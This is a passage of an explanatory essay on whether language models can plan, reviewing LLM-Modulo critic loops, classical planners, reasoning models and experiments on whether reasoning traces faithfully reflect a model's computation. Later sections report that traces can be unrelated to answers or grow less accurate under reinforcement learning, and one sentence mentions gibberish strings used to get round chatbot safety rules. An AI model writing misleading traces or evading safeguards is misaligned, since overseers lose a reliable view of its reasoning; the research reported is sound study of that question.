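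GPT-4o's jump from 3.4 to 40 percent on multi-city trips may overstate the improvement in planning. Without the critics, GPT-4o scored lower than a smaller model from the same family, which suggests that it lost points for answers in the wrong format. The system's first critic checks the format, so some of the gain may have come from fixing it.

The researchers used the benchmarks' own grading code as critics. This made the test favourable, because a business that wants its travel booked seldom has such code. They did find that GPT-4 Turbo could write critics that worked as well as the originals after small repairs, such as fixing syntax. The guarantee also covers only what the critics check. In the meeting task, the aim is to see as many friends as possible, but the critic that Gundawar and colleagues describe checks only that each planned meeting can take place, so a workable plan that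 leaves out a friend could pass.

Since the loop allows ten attempts and the baseline only one, some of the improvement must come from extra guesses. The content of the feedback also mattered, at least for GPT-4o mini on calendars. The model did consistently worse when told only that the proposed time didn't work than when given a list of the clashes, though naming just the first clash worked about as well as naming them all. In the earlier GPT-4 experiments, by contrast, repeating the same prompt usually beat detailed criticism. Two changes to the loop helped more. Asking for several solutions at once raised GPT-4o mini's calendar score after ten rounds from 61.6 to 87.4 percent. Deleting hotels that a critic had already ruled out raised GPT-4o's itinerary score from 21.1 to 36.1 percent.

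### The cost of repeated calls

Gundawar and colleagues stopped at ten rounds because of the expense. Katz, Kokel and colleagues at IBM Research think this style of planning wastes computation. Their paper *Thought of Search* (2024) criticises methods that call a language model repeatedly during a search, and proposes having the model write the search code once instead. The model writes one function that lists every state reachable in a single move from the current state, and another that tests whether a state meets the goal. An ordinary search program then uses these functions to look for a solution without the model. On four kinds of search problem, this approach solved every instance with a few calls to the model, whereas the methods it was compared with needed hundreds of thousands of calls and solved fewer instances.

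An earlier version of the work, *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency* (2024), shows how this works for the Game of 24. A puzzle has at most 4,573 states, so a program can try them all. Using code written by an open model, the search took 3.6 to 6.9 seconds to process 1,362 puzzles, about as long as a single GPT-4 call. It solved all 1,361 that had a solution and correctly reported that the other had none. LLM-Modulo could never determine that a puzzle has no solution, because failed guesses don't prove that it's impossible.

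The guarantee holds only if the code is right, as *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) notes. In the printed example, the model's first goal test checked only the first number in the list, so it would have accepted 24 with other numbers still unused. The model corrected the function after the user asked how many numbers a finished puzzle has. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues later replaced this human help with automatic tests of the code and again reached 100 percent accuracy. Their system is also a loop in which a model proposes and a program checks, but it runs once for each kind of problem instead of once for each problem.

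Kambhampati and colleagues concede much of the point about efficiency. They write that a conventional solver may need orders of magnitude fewer resources for problems it can handle. They defend LLM-Modulo for problems that no solver's language can express in full. Their example is mission planning at NASA, where various people and programs each check a plan from their own perspective and can at best report that they have no objection. That is a fair reply, but it weakens the guarantee, because a lack of objections doesn't prove that a plan is correct.

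This difficulty is greater for open-ended work, because no program can certify that an essay is good or a business strategy wise. In their position paper, Kambhampati and his co-authors accept that such tasks are unlikely to have a verifier, and they allow language models to serve as soft critics without guaranteed soundness. They also admit that building a verifier can take substantial work even where one is possible. LLM-Modulo is therefore most reliable on problems that people already know how to state precisely, and for many of those a conventional planner is a serious alternative.

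### Robots and box-pushing puzzles

In *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, Mendez-Mendez (2025) built 16 planners on the LLM-Modulo pattern and compared them with conventional planners on problems in which a robot must choose both its actions and its exact positions. The tasks included packing boxes onto a small square and sending two rovers to collect samples and take photographs. In each LLM-Modulo planner, a language model replaced part of a conventional system, which still checked the results. Across 13,750 runs, each limited to 300 seconds, the conventional planners had higher success rates overall and were much faster in every domain. All the language-model versions did poorly on the rover tasks. Some failed by declaring a solvable problem impossible, which more computing time would not have fixed.

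Versions that answered immediately did as well as or better than versions that reasoned at length in 129 of 132 comparisons. This fits the idea behind LLM-Modulo, since many quick guesses and a good checker were more useful than a few careful guesses. Mendez-Mendez used small, fast models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini), gave them no solved examples, and notes that other choices might do better. The tasks also came with complete formal descriptions, and Kambhampati had conceded that solvers are more efficient in such cases. The study is strong evidence against swapping a language model into a planner that already works, but it doesn't test the messier problems for which he recommends LLM-Modulo.

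Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, found that outside tools can also fail to help when the model misreads the problem. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, simplified to a straight corridor with one box and one goal. GPT-5-mini did only slightly better with a solver than alone. The problem descriptions it wrote for the solver contained syntax errors in only 7 of 320 runs. Far more often, the description was well formed but wrong, typically because the model had miscounted the corridor's length, so the solver returned a correct plan for a corridor of the wrong length.

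Monti and colleagues call their set-up LLM-Modulo, but their language model only wrote the problem file, and the solver found the plan. Kambhampati considers this translator's role too narrow. Their result therefore provides little evidence about the loop in which a model guesses and checkers criticise. It shows what happens when nobody checks the problem statement, which Kambhampati makes the user's job.

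### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Kambhampati and colleagues considered two earlier systems, FunSearch and AlphaGeometry, similar in spirit to their design. In both, a language model proposes solutions to mathematical problems and a separate program evaluates them. They also said that people who automate programming had always used this approach because they had no ready-made solver.

A much larger example of generation with a sound checker came from software in October 2026. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years. Claude wrote 180 million lines of them, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and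 found bugs that had gone undetected for years. No person could read that much, but nobody has to, because a proof checker is a sound verifier that rejects any proof with an invalid step. The parallel with LLM-Modulo is inferred from the two designs, and Kambhampati is not known to have drawn it.

The project shows how far the approach can go when the model's guesses are good. In 2024 the model's proposals were usually the weak point, as the 10 percent result on renamed blocks problems showed. Claude could evidently produce a great many correct proofs, so the remaining question is what they establish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points that programmers use for testing, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those bounds the programs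 will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, though they could still compute the wrong answer.

A few weeks earlier, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) had made the general point in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. They were writing about another case in which Claude formalised code and found bugs. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in the argument, but it agrees with the evidence from Sokoban and PlanBench.

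## Reasoning models and the meaning of their written steps

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of what are now called reasoning models. These models write intermediate text, often pages of it, before they answer, and their developers train them so that this text tends to end in correct answers. Within about a week Kambhampati's group had run o1-preview on the PlanBench blocks problems, and the results led it to revise its account of what language models do.

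### o1 against a classical planner

The group reported these results for o1-preview in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (an LRM is a large reasoning model):

| Blocks problems | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 3 to 5 blocks (600) | 97.8% | 40 seconds |
| Renamed with misleading words (600) | 52.8% | 83 seconds |
| Renamed with random strings (600) | 37.3% | 111 seconds |
| Plain, 6 to 20 blocks (110) | 23.6% | not given |
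| Plain, unsolvable (100) | 27% | not given |

None of the earlier models in the same comparison solved more than 62.6 percent of the plain problems or reached 5 percent on those with misleading words. o1-preview had trouble with long plans and unsolvable problems. The larger problems needed plans of at least 20 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. The researchers made 100 problems unsolvable by adding a condition that conflicted with the rest of the goal. The model produced a full plan anyway for 54 of them and an empty one for another 19. When the names were random strings, it identified only 16 percent of the unsolvable problems and labelled 11.5 percent of the solvable ones impossible.

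Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in the three sets of 600, taking about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. In the same comparison, o1-preview cost $42 per hundred problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4. o1-preview also seemed to be limited in how much intermediate text it could write, which may explain some of its failures. Unlike o1, a planner needs a formal description of the problem, but the group pointed out that an ordinary language model can usually write one for much less money.

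In the journal version of this work, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, Valmeekam et al. (2025) covered DeepSeek's R1, an open reasoning model, as well as o1. They reported that other ways of spending the same money on extra computation could match o1's performance. They also raised o1's scores by placing it inside a larger system.

### Checking moves into training

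Kambhampati's group had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but it wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as "an approximate reasoner". This was a real concession, because o1's 224 correct plans for problems written in random strings are hard to attribute to remembered text.

In a later position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, Kambhampati and colleagues explained where the improvement came from, using R1 as their example. The developers collect many problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing intermediate text and then an answer. The program checks only the answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. This is the same guess-and-check loop as in LLM-Modulo, but it runs during training. Kambhampati and colleagues described the result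 as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters".

Kambhampati is right that no verifier is running when a customer later asks a question, so although the model has become more likely to guess correctly, nothing stops it from returning a wrong answer. But a skill learned from a verifier can still be the model's own, just as a student who learned from a teacher's marking can do the sums.

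Three claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that a reasoning model's answers carry no guarantee of correctness. The second, which dates from the GPT-4 years, is that language models lack the competence to plan. The newest is that the reasoning trace, the text before the answer, is not a faithful account of how the model reached the answer. Each claim needs different evidence, because a model without a guarantee may still be right nearly every time, and a misleading trace may come before an excellent plan.

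### Why Kambhampati objects to "thinking"

DeepSeek had drawn attention to an "aha moment", when R1 wrote "aha" partway through a problem as if it had suddenly seen the solution. Kambhampati and colleagues replied that a person's "aha" marks a change in their state of mind, whereas the only change for the model's next step is one more token in its context. They prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens" for the text a model writes before its answer. In their view, readers who skim pages of this text, find familiar phrases and judge the whole plausible are supplying the meaning themselves.

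Kambhampati's group also distrusts trace length as a measure of effort. DeepSeek had treated R1's growing traces as a sign that it was learning to reason. The group examined the training method and argued that it rewards longer text anyway, because it spreads the reward for a correct answer evenly over all the preceding tokens.

The tokens can still contribute to the model's computation, and *State over Tokens* (2025) offers an account of how they do so that does not depend on their English meaning. A language model starts each computation afresh and passes results forward only through the text it has written, so the tokens store the state of a longer process. The same words may be working storage for the model and an argument for the reader, but they can serve one role without serving the other. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's internal representation of a renamed action improved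 as its solution went on, which fits this account.

### The maze experiment

Nobody can check pages of R1's English line by line. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod, Kambhampati and colleagues therefore trained small models to write traces in a format that a program can check.

The task is to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of them walls, by moving up, down, left or right. A standard search method called A* solves it. For each cell n that it considers, A* computes

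f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps taken from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the steps remaining, here the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It keeps an open list of cells waiting to be explored and a closed list of cells already explored. At each turn it closes the open cell with the lowest f and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, until it closes the goal.

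The researchers had A* print each operation. If the start is at (1,3) and the goal at (2,5), the trace begins with "create 1 3 c0 c3", because the start is zero steps from itself and an estimated three from the goal. The next operation is "close 1 3 c0 c3". If the cell above is free, "create 1 4 c1 c2" follows. Each training example consisted of a maze, its complete A* trace and the correct path. The models had about 380 million parameters, a vocabulary of 944 tokens and no earlier training. The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes without loops and another on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls.

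At test time, a validator replayed each trace the model wrote. It rejected the trace if an operation entered a wall, jumped to a non-adjacent cell or closed a cell that was not on the open list. It also rejected any trace that never closed the goal or that led to a different path from the model's answer.

The model trained on loop-free mazes solved 79.9 percent of new ones, and 97.7 percent of its correct answers came with a valid trace. For the model trained on mazes with random walls, the figures were 56.2 and 81.1 percent, so nearly one correct path in five followed a faulty search. The link was weaker still on difficult mazes, where a model trained on traces of up to 3,500 tokens solved only 16.2 percent of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500, and barely half of its solutions had valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that trace validity does not reliably predict a correct answer.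 That is fair for the hard cases, but it gives too little weight to the 97.7 percent figure, since one bad operation invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens.

They then shuffled the traces in the training data. A maze might now come with the record of a search through some other maze, from a different start to a different goal, followed by the correct path for the original. The model still learned to write something that looked like A*, but the content had no connection with the problem. Each cell gives the percentage of test mazes solved:

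| Training mazes | Training text | Tested on loop-free mazes | Tested on caves | Tested on random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | path only | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free | correct trace and path | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free | swapped trace and path | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | correct trace and path | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | swapped trace and path | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

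None of the swapped models' traces was valid, yet these models did about as well as the others or better. Writing a trace raised accuracy from 10 to about 80 percent, but the trace did not have to describe the maze. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces in a smaller run, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100 percent. This suggests that the models benefited more from a consistent pattern than from a correct one.

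After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths, the random-walls model with correct traces improved from 56.2 to 89.1 percent accuracy, but the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. Both figures rose for the loop-free model.

Trace length was also a poor guide to difficulty. On mazes like those in its training data, the loop-free model wrote longer traces for harder problems, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would be perfect agreement in order). On random-wall grids, the correlation was 0.02. The model solved 5 of 100 open grids, which had nothing between start and goal, and often wrote until it ran out of space.

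Valmeekam and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, that the intermediate tokens are additions to the prompt that the model has learned to make. For a task T there may be some added text PA such that

P(model solves T given T + PA) > P(model solves T given T alone),

and nothing requires PA to make sense to a person. Users who get round a chatbot's safety rules with strings of gibberish rely on the same fact.

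### From small models to commercial ones

The swapping experiment shows that a trace can improve answers even when it is unrelated to the problem. It leaves open whether a model trained on relevant traces uses their content. Commercial models differ from the maze models in two ways that matter here. They learn English from text in which the steps of an argument usually bear on its conclusion, and they write their own traces during reinforcement learning, whereas the researchers imposed traces on the maze models. But training that rewards only the final answer does not directly reward an accurate trace, and the fall from 81 to 43 percent shows that traces can become less accurate under such training.

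Kambhampati's group has some evidence from larger models. It fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, on the mazes and got largely the same pattern. It also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, and those trained on incorrect intermediate steps did better than those trained on correct ones. These experiments answer the objection about size, but the researchers still supplied the traces.

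A direct way to test whether a model uses its trace is to delete part of the trace and see if the answer changes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test using four-in-a-row, a board game on a grid of four rows and nine columns, in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They played 27 models against each other and collected 9,696 traces from the 14 models whose full traces they could read. A judging model turned each trace into a tree of the moves and replies mentioned in it.

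The traces often covered positions several moves ahead. But for every model the researchers analysed, a formula that scored only the position right after the candidate move predicted the model's choice from its tree better than one that took later moves into account. They then cut passages from the traces of three models and had each model choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 percent of turns, while removing the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it in at most 1.2 percent. When they put back only the passages on the chosen move itself, without the replies and counter-replies, the choice changed in fewer than 5 percent of turns.

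This result partly contradicts Kambhampati's view and partly supports it. The text about a move influenced whether the model played it, so these traces, unlike the swapped ones, were not irrelevant filler. But a reader would have thought that the model chose by looking ahead, and mostly it did not. Chen and colleagues note that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model predicts them badly. They studied only one game and had to leave out the leading commercial models, whose makers publish only summaries of the traces.

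In a study by Kambhampati's group, people who could not check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one after seeing the trace or a summary of it than after seeing the answer alone. Some safety researchers still find traces informative about how a model behaves and want developers to keep them readable. Kambhampati and colleagues think it is unwise to rely on traces where safety is at stake and would have an outside party check the solution. They don't rule out that traces can mean something, but they say any readable meaning may be an accident of the training data. Their criticism does not cover the commands an agent sends to other programs, which must make sense outside the model and may have irreversible effects.

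### Competence after GPT-5

The claim that language models cannot plan has fared much worse. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from a recent planning competition and later added models from 2026. The problems are far harder than PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks. The models received formal descriptions and no tools, and a validator checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core:

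| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

LAMA is the planner that earlier studies used for comparison, and Scorpion Maidu won the 2023 competition's track for finding any valid plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems is small, and results differed widely between domains. It solved all 45 problems about tightening nuts with spanners that wear out, compared with 30 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 31. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps.

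GPT-4.1, which did not have this kind of reasoning training, failed every renamed problem. Kambhampati's old claim therefore holds up reasonably well for the models he made it about, but not for their successors. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems after the renaming, which he had used to separate planning from recall.

Familiarity may still account for some of that score. In its traces for four of the domains, Gemini identified the disguised domain from its structure, recognising Sokoban, for instance, by its grid and pushing moves. In the other four, Gemini never named the domain in its traces and solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names, so Corrêa and colleagues concluded that recall could not explain its ability. Their argument assumes that the traces show whether Gemini recognised a domain. If Kambhampati is right about traces, a model could recognise a domain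 without naming it. Whatever the traces contain, the loss of only seven problems is still evidence against dependence on familiar words.

Planners still use far less energy and hardware than reasoning models, as R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Planners are also well ahead at finding the shortest plan, which this test did not require.

An average score can also conceal an ability that is not improving. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about parts of planning. A statistical model with two separate abilities explained the answers best. One ability covers single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it changes. The other covers the problem as a whole, such as which facts any sequence of actions could ever bring about. The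 chance of a correct answer is the product

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ is the model's level in each ability, b is the question's difficulty in it, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Because the terms multiply, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. If a model's chances are 0.9 on the single-step part and 0.2 on the other, it answers correctly 18 percent of the time, and raising 0.9 to 0.99 brings that only to about 20 percent.

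Larger models and longer traces improved the single-step ability but barely improved the other. This may help explain why o1-preview did not identify most unsolvable problems, since recognising that no plan exists requires knowing everything that is reachable. The models were small, however, so the result cannot show that Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same weakness.

Kambhampati now writes less harshly about the competence of reasoning models. The 2026 version of his position paper credits them with leading recent advances in planning and problem solving, and treats the benefit of intermediate tokens as beyond dispute. He is harsher about the traces, which he called "mumblings" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026).

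### Correct answers without a guarantee

None of these results contradicts the claim about guarantees. A sound planner returns no plan when it fails, but a language model can return a wrong plan that looks right, so Corrêa and colleagues had to run every plan through a validator.

The difference matters more when a system carries out actions as it plans. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 tasks in plain language and checked every action against a hidden formal description. The best set-up solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks when it could write out a whole plan first. When agents carried out actions one at a time, and an impossible action ended the attempt, the best solved 40 percent. An agent could have written the full plan before acting, so the lower score came from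 how the agents worked. They changed the state far more often than they checked it. They also recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10 percent of attempts. Some of the four models were as old as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so these figures are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.
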